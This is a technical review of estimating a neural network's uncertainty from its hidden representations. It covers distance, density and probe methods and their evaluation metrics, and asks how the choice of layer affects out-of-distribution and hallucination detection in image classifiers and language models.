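# Estimating uncertainty from a neural network's hidden representations: practical problems with layer, architecture and training

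## How uncertainty is read from hidden representations

Some methods use a neural network's hidden representations to estimate how far its answers can be trusted. A network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training and passes the result to the next layer. The list that an intermediate layer produces for an input is the input's hidden representation at that layer, and the numbers in it are called activations. The methods fit a small statistical model to recorded activations and use it to give each new answer an uncertainty score. They are called post-hoc because they are applied after training and leave the network's weights unchanged.

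The probability a classifier attaches to its answer can be misleadingly high, which is a reason to look at its hidden representations as well. This probability comes from the softmax function, which exponentiates the score of each class and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to one. The exponential turns modest differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91% for the predicted digit. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why this happens. Training data constrain the network's function only near the data. Farther away, the function can extrapolate to an extreme score, which the softmax converts into near-certainty.

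### From input to hidden representation

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Its last block of layers produces a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the 49 positions gives one vector of 2,048 numbers, which a final linear layer turns into class scores. Earlier blocks have finer grids and fewer numbers per position. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the representation after each block. The error rate was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the photograph that the layer below it lacked, so the improvement must come from deeper layers representing the class information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily.

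Transformer language models, the kind behind current chatbots, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each one. Every layer updates every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it, so each hidden representation belongs to a particular layer and token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. Both have 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 activations per token, so a 50-token answer generates 1,600 vectors. Normally, the last layer's vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token, and the program discards most of the rest.

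Post-hoc estimation uses the hidden representations of a network that has already been trained. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, saves the vectors from a chosen point in it, and fits an estimator to them. For each new input, the estimator takes the vector from the same point and returns an uncertainty score. Alain and Bengio, who fit classifiers to hidden representations, compare these classifiers to thermometers because measuring with them does not change the network.

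The score may reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and no model can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the choice of model and the limits of its training data, so more data or a better model would reduce it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) notes that larger language models tend to have less epistemic uncertainty, but that an ambiguous question stays ambiguous however large the model.

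### Fitting a density or a distance

One use of the saved vectors is to measure how unusual a new vector looks beside them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave an early version for image classifiers that works on a pre-trained network without retraining. For each class $c$, they average the training images' vectors at the penultimate layer to get a mean $\mu_c$. They then pool the deviations from these means into a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which all classes share. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new representation $h$ to class $c$ is

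$$d_c^2(h) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c),$$

and the distance to the nearest class mean serves as the uncertainty score.

The inverse covariance measures each direction in units of the spread that the training activations show along it. Take a single class with mean zero and only two activations, uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) lie equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, at $\sqrt{5}$. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

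$$\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{1^2}{0.25}=5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{0.25}=16.25.$$

The second activation has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean, which makes (1, 2) the much more unusual point.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of house numbers as the out-of-distribution images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to each image and taking a weighted sum of distances from several layers raised the detection rate to 96.4%.

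A Gaussian mixture drops the assumption that each class forms one ellipsoidal cloud. It models the density of representations as a weighted sum of several Gaussians,

$$p(h)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where the weights $\pi_k$ add up to one, and $-\log p(h)$ is the uncertainty score. (With one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, the log density of a class is $-d_c^2/2$ plus a constant, which is how the two scores are related.) Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, fitted five Gaussians per class and took $-\log p(h)$ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They got an aleatoric measure from the same fit. Bayes' rule converts the class densities into a probability for each class given $h$, and the spread of those probabilities shows whether $h$ lies between classes. Densities are hard to estimate in thousands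 of dimensions, so they first compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

Nothing in either fit records which of the network's answers were wrong.

### Training a probe

A probe uses exactly that information. It is a small classifier that takes the hidden representation as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. The term comes from Alain and Bengio, whose probes predicted the class of the image. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) was an early step from there to uncertainty: it puts a class-predicting probe on every layer, then trains a second model on the probes' outputs to predict whether the network classified the image correctly. The common form today skips the intermediate stage and applies logistic regression directly to one representation:

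$$p(\text{correct}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. With weights (1.0, 0.8) and bias 0.2, the activation (1.2, −0.5) gives $1.2-0.4+0.2=1.0$, so the probe estimates the probability of a correct answer as $\sigma(1.0)$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights and bias to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. This example adds 0.31 to the loss if the answer was right and 1.31 if it was wrong.

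In an early example for language models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a classification head to models of up to 52 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to predict, at the last token of a question, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". Its true value for each question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. Fine-tuning changes the network, so this was not strictly post-hoc estimation, but later work, including that of Hager and colleagues, keeps the target and trains only a linear layer. Azaria and Mitchell did not change their language models. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language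 model, where guessing would give about 50%. Their labels record whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it, which is a slightly different target from whether the model's own answer is correct.

### Three jobs for one score

People want an uncertainty score for at least three purposes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs from a different source than the training data. Error ranking means giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. Calibration means producing probabilities that match observed accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated OOD detection and error prediction as separate tasks in 2016, but researchers have often tested a score on one and recommended it for the other.

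The usual measure for both tasks is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher uncertainty score than a random negative one. The positives are OOD inputs in one task and wrong answers in the other. Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

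A good AUROC on one task guarantees little on the other. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) has a simple case built from handwritten digits. The training set, Dirty-MNIST, mixes clear digits with ambiguous ones that have several plausible labels, and pictures of clothing serve as OOD inputs. In a suitably regularised network, the density of hidden representations separates the clothing from the digits. It does not separate the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. The network saw plenty of ambiguous digits in training, so their representations are not unusual at all, and yet these are the images on which any classifier will often be wrong. If the two groups of digits had identical densities and the errors fell at random among the ambiguous ones, the score could reach an AUROC of 1.0 at finding clothing and 0.5 at finding errors. The entropy of the softmax output, by contrast, does pick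 out the ambiguous digits. (Regularisation matters here because of feature collapse, the mapping of different inputs to nearly the same representation; in two unregularised networks the densities of clothing and digits overlapped as well.)

The same split appears outside toy data. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better than confidence-based ones at spotting OOD medical images but worse at spotting failures. A network may also classify an OOD input correctly, and Postels and colleagues argued in 2020 that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for OOD inputs on which performance drops. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based scores do not strictly address OOD detection either, because they measure whether a representation is atypical, and an input from another source can have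 a typical one.

Calibration is a matter of the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this, they sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

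where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their average confidence. If 60 predictions have confidence 0.9 but only 48 are right, and 40 have confidence 0.6 and 24 are right, the ECE is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0=0.06$. Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network from the 1990s was close to calibrated on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, while a far more accurate 110-layer ResNet was markedly overconfident.

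AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the ECE a great deal. A Mahalanobis distance of 16.25, for example, is not a probability. Platt scaling can turn it into one by fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to held-out answers labelled right or wrong, but it cannot repair a bad ranking. ECE figures from different papers should be compared with care, because the binning varies. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, whereas *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. The definition of calibration also varies. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how well uncertainty correlates with model performance, which is closer to error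 ranking.

### Scores computed from the output alone

Any estimate from hidden representations should be compared with baselines that use only the model's output. The baseline that requires the least computation is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it ranks errors well even though its values are misleading. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.93, but the average probability assigned to a wrong answer was still 80%. The AUROC is high partly because it gives little weight to false alarms when errors are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to them, was 0.43 for finding errors, compared with 0.05 for random scores. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is a similar measure that uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest.

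Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several predictions for the same input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and average their predictions. Where the networks disagree, the average spreads out over several classes. Gal and Ghahramani get a similar effect from one network by using dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, at test time as well. They run the same input through the network $T$ times and use the average and variance of the results.

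For free-form text, entropy over individual wordings can overstate uncertainty, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. If ten sampled answers are all worded differently, but seven mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.61 (in natural logarithms). Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30.

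Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared semantic entropy with a logistic regression probe on the model's final hidden state. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.79. The probe's AUROC was 0.69, about the same as ordinary entropy's, and it did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. These results are poor, but they cover only one simple probe at one layer. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it misses errors that a probe might still detect.

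### What the method saves, and what it leaves open

The main advantage of reading uncertainty from hidden representations is that it takes little computation. A five-member ensemble requires five training runs and five passes per input, and Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question before comparing their meanings. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters and uses a vector that the network already computes in a single forward pass. The network doesn't need retraining, so the method suits models already in use, and it can perform as well as methods that need more computation. In the 2020 experiments of Postels and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers reached an OOD-detection AUROC of 0.74 using the density at its deepest layer, compared with 0.72 for an ensemble of ten. However, the method requires access to the activations,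 so Farquhar and colleagues could not run their probe on GPT-4, whose hidden states OpenAI did not expose at the time.

Estimating uncertainty from hidden representations requires choosing a layer, an estimator and training data, and in a language model also a token position. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers because they had no firm reason to prefer any. The token may be the last one of the question, before the model has written anything, or the last one of the answer; another option is to average over many tokens. The estimator may be a distance, a mixture or a probe, each with its own settings. Srey and colleagues compare 19 ways of turning a model's internal signals and output probabilities into input for a probe. The training data depends on the estimator. A density estimate needs representative inputs, while a probe needs answers that a person or another model has marked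 right or wrong, including enough wrong ones. Hager and colleagues point out that strong models now answer many existing datasets almost perfectly, which leaves a probe with hardly any errors to learn from.

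## Layer choice in image classifiers

Early layers of an image classifier keep most of the detail in a photograph, including detail irrelevant to its class, while later layers keep mainly the information needed to classify it. A score fitted at one layer can therefore detect unusual inputs that the same kind of score misses at another. In experiments, scores from early layers have sometimes worked much better than those from later layers and sometimes much worse.

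### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show how a late layer can miss a plainly unusual input. Each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, with a small chance of being flipped. Because $x_2$ carries no information about the label, a network can reach the best possible accuracy with the hidden representation $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which stays the same however extreme $x_2$ is.

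The test input (1, 1000) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $1^2+1000^2=1{,}000{,}001$ from the mean of the inputs. In the hidden representation, the squared distance is 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0). A better estimator or more training data would not help with this extreme case of feature collapse, because the representation no longer contains the second coordinate, which makes the input unusual.

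Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what $x_2$ represents, which can't be determined from the training labels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that a wildly abnormal value is worth knowing about if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. It also depends on whether the detector is meant to find OOD inputs or rank predictions by their likelihood of error. If the sign rule still holds so far from the training data, the network classifies (1, 1000) correctly, so low uncertainty is a failure of OOD detection but not of error ranking.

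Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on this problem and followed a training point and a copy shifted only along the second coordinate through its layers. With a tight limit on the size of each layer's weights, the two points were still separate at the penultimate layer. With a looser limit they merged there, but an earlier layer still separated them. This suggests two ways to avoid losing the separation. One is to train the network under a constraint that keeps it sensitive to changes in the input, as *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) does. The other, for a network that is already trained, is to read an earlier layer.

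### What the entropy inequality implies

Postels and colleagues expressed the loss of information with depth as an inequality. Write $x$ for the input and $z_0,\dots,z_{L-2}$ for the successive hidden representations of a network with $L$ layers. Then

$$H(x)\;\ge\;H(z_0)\;\ge\;\dots\;\ge\;H(z_{L-2}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average of $-\log p$. Each representation is a deterministic function of the one before. Such a function can send two values to one, but it cannot split one value into two, so the entropy can fall or stay level and never rise.

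This reasoning holds for discrete variables, but the paper's proof also applies it to differential entropy, the version for continuous variables, where it fails. Doubling every activation loses no information, yet it raises the differential entropy by $\log 2$ per dimension. The discrete inequality does cover activations stored in a computer, because they take finitely many values. But the Gaussian mixtures in the experiments estimate continuous densities, and log densities from different layers are not on the same scale.

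Postels and colleagues conclude from the inequality that scores from deeper layers are less conservative, meaning less likely to mark an input as unusual. This is partly right in the discrete case, where the probability of a representation is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that map to it, so the surprise $-\log p$ of an input cannot rise with depth. But detection depends on the order of the scores, and the surprise of ordinary inputs can fall too.

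Suppose four inputs A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01 in the training data. If a layer merges D with A, the pair has probability 0.51, and D becomes one of the least surprising inputs. If the layer merges A with B, the pair has probability 0.8, and D stands out more than before. The entropy falls either way, from 1.07 to 1.02 in the first case and to 0.54 in the second. So the inequality allows a deeper layer to be either a worse or a better detector. It does guarantee that no later layer can recover a distinction the network has already dropped.

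### The same density at four depths

Postels and colleagues trained two kinds of network. The first was a multilayer perceptron with 100 units in each hidden layer, where every unit takes input from all units in the layer below. They trained it separately on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). The second was a ResNet18, an 18-layer network from the same family as ResNet-50, which they trained separately on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They fitted their Gaussian mixtures at each of four depths, after compressing the ResNet's larger representations to 512 dimensions. They repeated the procedure five times and compared the results with those of ensembles of ten networks.

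In one test, the researchers rotated the digits in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the house numbers. At each step they measured accuracy and the AUROC for telling shifted images from the originals. Densities at shallow layers separated the two groups at smaller shifts. Densities at deep layers did so only at larger shifts, and behaved much like ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. When uncertainty is used to rank likely errors, flagging a slightly rotated digit is a false alarm if the network still classifies it correctly.

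Postels and colleagues also computed the aleatoric measure at each depth and checked how accuracy changed as they included test images with higher uncertainty. This test is closer to error ranking. Deep layers did about as well as the entropy of the softmax output, while shallow layers could do poorly, notably in the ResNet18 trained on house numbers. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of fitting densities in very many dimensions.

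The other main test used images from different sources. The table gives the AUROC for the two ResNet18 networks. Layer numbers count every operation, including normalisation and activation functions, so an 18-layer network can have a layer 34. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Trained on | Images to detect | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
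| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | STL-10 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | Rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| SVHN | Flipped vertically | 0.506 | 0.520 | 0.551 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
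| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped vertically | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.537 | 0.714 | 0.789 |

When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, an AUROC of 0.042 means that the ranking was almost perfectly inverted, with a house number scoring higher than a CIFAR-10 test image only about 4% of the time. Generative models of images were already known to fail in a similar way, since they can assign higher probability to images from an unfamiliar source than to images like those they were trained on. Layer 34 is the only layer at which house numbers usually score higher than CIFAR-10 images, and its small lead over the ensemble there is well within the standard deviation of about 0.05 across the five runs.

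Reversing the sign of the score would not fix the shallow layers. It would raise the result for house numbers from 0.042 to 0.958, but lower the result for white noise from a perfect 1.000 to zero. Choosing a layer by testing on only one set of unusual images is therefore risky. Someone who tested only on white noise would find the first three depths equally perfect, but all three would rank house numbers backwards.

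Swapping the two datasets also changes the order of the layers. For the network trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images falls steadily with depth, from 0.991 to 0.907, and the first layer outperforms the ensemble. For rotated house numbers, the AUROC instead rises from 0.615 at the first layer to 0.918 at the last. Postels and colleagues explain this by noting that shallow convolutional layers respond to small local patterns such as edges, and a rotated image is still made of ordinary edges. The perceptron isn't limited to local patterns, because each of its first-layer units draws on the whole image. Trained on digits, it detected digits rotated by 90 degrees with an AUROC of 0.978 at its first layer and 0.935 at its fourth.

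Depth generally mattered less in the perceptrons, and no score was inverted. In the perceptron trained on digits, the AUROC for detecting clothing fell from 0.975 at the first layer to 0.811 at the fourth, compared with 0.896 for the ensemble. In the perceptron trained on clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits was between 0.975 and 0.991 at all four layers.

Layer 34, which gave good results, has only 10 dimensions, one per class, and its activations are the class scores that go into the softmax. A density fitted there describes the network's output and not, strictly speaking, a hidden representation. The OOD comparison also skips the layers between 19 and 34, so it omits the penultimate representation, the averaged vector just before the class scores, which Lee and colleagues had used for their basic distance score. The results on rotated images show only that the useful information appears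 somewhere in the second half of the network.

### Choosing a layer by neural collapse

The unusual inputs a classifier will meet in use can't be known in advance, so a rule for choosing a layer has to rely on ordinary data alone. Jimenez and Katzfuss base their rule on neural collapse, in which the representations of training images in each class shrink towards the class mean late in training. They use neural collapse, which can be measured, as a stand-in for feature collapse, which can affect any inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

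For each layer they compute two quantities. One is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the nearest class mean. The other is the share of the variance that lies within classes,

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their own class means, $\Sigma_T$ is their covariance around the overall mean, and the trace adds up the variances of all activations. They treat a layer as collapsed if NC1 is below 0.2. Among the remaining layers they pick the one with the highest nearest-mean accuracy, and where NC1 is very close to the cutoff they take the layers on both sides of it.

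A small example shows why this rule can work. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3 on one activation, with variance 1 within each class, and a second activation with variance 4 is unrelated to the class. The variance within classes is $1+4=5$ and the total variance is $1+9+4=14$, so NC1 is 0.36. If the next layer drops the second activation, NC1 falls to $1/10=0.1$. With normally distributed activations, the nearest-mean classifier is about 99.9% accurate at both layers. The rule therefore gives the earlier layer, where an extreme value of the second activation can still be detected. However, NC1 measures only how much variation remains within classes, so the chosen layer may still have lost the feature in which a future input is unusual.

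After choosing a layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss compress its representation, fit one Gaussian per class for OOD detection, and fit a new linear classifier for the predictions. They tested detection on the clear and ambiguous digits of Dirty-MNIST, again with clothing as the OOD images. For a ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 with both the original penultimate layer and the chosen one. For VGG-16, an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections, it rose from 0.93 to 1.0 with the chosen layer. However, the entropy of the predictions became slightly worse at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.93 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.98 to 0.95 for VGG-16.

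They claim that the method matches or exceeds approaches that retrain the network, and on these digits it does. But they did not test it on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the pair on which the choice of layer made the largest difference in 2020. Their CIFAR-10 experiment measures only performance on ordinary test images, with a wide ResNet and ten random seeds. The expected calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The choice of layer may not be what caused this large improvement in calibration, because the new classifier also averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights, which by itself tends to reduce overconfidence. The comparison does not include the same classifier fitted to the last layer, which would have separated the two effects.

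### Combining several layers

If different layers detect different OOD inputs, a score that combines several layers might remove the need to choose one. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers in 2018, but Postels and colleagues point out that their method needed OOD examples to learn each layer's weight.

Benkert, Prabhushankar and Al Regib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, find the weights without such examples. They attach small classifiers at regular intervals along the network. Each has an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data (an approximate Gaussian process), and the final score is a weighted average of their uncertainties,

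$$u(x)=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,u_i(x)}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

To set the weights $r_i$, they hold back 10% of the training images and ignore their labels. They mark an image as uncertain if the predicted class changes often enough from one classifier to the next. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts this mark from the separate scores, and use its coefficients as the weights.

They also prove that if the first layer never maps two different inputs to the same point, then some weighted sum of the distances between two inputs at all layers equals their distance in the input space. However, the weights in the proof depend on the pair of inputs, whereas the method uses a single set for every image. The result therefore shows that the layers together retain the information, but not that the fitted weights will extract it.

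The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.946 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.927 for the plain network and 0.943 for an ensemble of five. SNGP, which retrains the network with constrained weights and a Gaussian-process output, did better at 0.976, although Benkert and colleagues write that their method outperforms the other single-pass methods. Their claim is better supported in deeper networks and on CIFAR-100. SNGP fell to 0.906 with a ResNet-101 and 0.847 with a ResNet-152, while the combined score stayed at about 0.94. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the combined score reached 0.955, against 0.859 for the plain network and 0.900 for SNGP.

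These figures all come from CIFAR experiments in which the researchers trained the small classifiers jointly with the main network. Joint training changes the main network's representations, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points. The researchers tested the post-hoc version only on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where they added the classifiers to a finished ResNet-101. The AUROC for detecting corrupted photographs rose from 0.867 to 0.885, and in a vision transformer from 0.822 to 0.851. These gains are modest, and they concern corrupted versions of familiar images, not images from a new source.

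The weight given to each layer matters a great deal. When Benkert and colleagues weighted every layer equally, the AUROC for house numbers dropped from 0.946 to 0.840, well below the plain network's score. Including uninformative layers in the average can lower the AUROC by more than the informative layers raise it.

One of their experiments does address error ranking. They trained networks on CT scans of organs taken in one plane, then looked for misclassified scans in a test set that mixed that plane with another. Across the six combinations, the combined score's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.024 higher than the plain network's. Here too they trained the small classifiers together with the network.

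### Intermediate layers of large pretrained models

Many image systems now start from a large pretrained model. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven families of such models. The main one is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and a low maximum probability marks the photograph as OOD. The researchers passed intermediate representations through the model's own final projection and computed this maximum probability at every layer.

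In most of the models, the final layer was the best single layer or close to it. Using an earlier layer instead seldom helped, and any gains were small and depended on the model. Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, at least in CLIP. To choose the layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues considered combinations of up to five that always included the last. For each combination, they plotted a histogram of the averaged scores on unlabelled ordinary images, and they kept the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy.

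The table shows the results with ImageNet as the ordinary data. Each cell gives two false positive rates, first for the last layer and then for the combination. The false positive rate is the percentage of OOD images accepted as ordinary when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better. iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and SUN and Places contain scenes.

| CLIP model | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
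|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 33.9 → 12.0 | 41.0 → 29.0 | 46.7 → 35.7 | 60.9 → 39.4 | 45.6 → 29.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.7 → 16.0 | 37.4 → 45.6 | 43.7 → 35.7 | 57.3 → 25.5 | 42.3 → 30.7 |
| RN50x4 | 44.0 → 41.8 | 35.1 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 40.5 | 57.2 → 52.4 | 45.2 → 41.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24.9 → 25.2 | 29.6 → 29.2 | 35.5 → 35.0 | 58.7 → 59.0 | 37.2 → 37.1 |

Combining layers improved the average results of the two smaller transformers a lot, although ViT-B/16 got eight percentage points worse on SUN. The largest transformer, ViT-L/14, hardly changed. On OOD images chosen to resemble ImageNet classes, which are harder to detect, combining layers cut the average false positive rate from 85.1% to 74.8%.

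These comparisons are with the plain last-layer score, and stronger methods exist. The best competitor that needs no training also uses local regions of the image. Its average rate on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 was 33.1%, which is 2.4 points worse than the paper's method. When the ordinary data was Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of everyday objects, the competitor was slightly better, at 26.7% against 27.0%, although the paper's text claims the best average for its own method in both settings.

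Low entropy is also an indirect guide to a good combination, because a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. Still, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that combinations with lower entropy tended to have lower false positive rates in both ViT-B models. They also report that choosing layers at random performs similarly on average, but with high variance. The benefit was less dependable outside CLIP. Results for ordinary supervised transformers barely changed, and the researchers list MAE and Perception Encoder among the models where the method is less effective.

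*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes combining layers instead of selecting particular ones. It cautions that results may differ between semantic shift, where the images show new classes, and covariate shift, where familiar classes look different. In the 2020 experiment, the foreign images correspond roughly to semantic shift and the rotated images to covariate shift.

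The best combination of layers depends on the ordinary data too. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked all combinations by their test results, and the top 50 for ImageNet and the top 50 for Pascal-VOC shared only four combinations. They conclude that no fixed set of layers works for every dataset. However, those four had an average false positive rate of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset. A fixed set would therefore have performed almost as well, but finding those four required test results that are not available in advance.

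## Layer choice in language models

For image classifiers, the best layer depended on which unusual inputs the score had to detect. Most work on language models instead trains probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the best layer is the one where a probe does this most reliably. The usual name for this task is hallucination detection, where a hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. The reported best layer varies between papers, perhaps partly because their probes do not all predict the same thing.

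### Why the last layer is often not the best

After a language model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the next token is probably a full stop, as it would be after "Canberra". Training shapes the last layer to predict the next token, and predicting this full stop doesn't require information about whether Sydney is correct. A middle layer may still represent that information in a form that a simple probe can use.

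Early layers have a different problem, which is that a token's vector takes several layers to reflect the question and the answer together. Before the first layer, the vector for "Sydney" reflects little more than the token itself. Because a single token's vector can gain information with depth, the entropy inequality for image classifiers does not apply to it, although it does hold for all the vectors of a layer taken together.

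Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, similarly hypothesize that middle layers represent abstract meaning, and that layers near the output bring back details of wording as the model prepares the next token. In an experiment consistent with this idea, they trained a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs at each layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The network had originally been trained to classify photographs too, so its last layer already suited the new classifier.

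### Where the best layer lies

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) compared layers in three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA). For probes applied before the model answers, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 53 of 64 in the largest. For probes applied after the answer, only the largest model's median changed, to 57.

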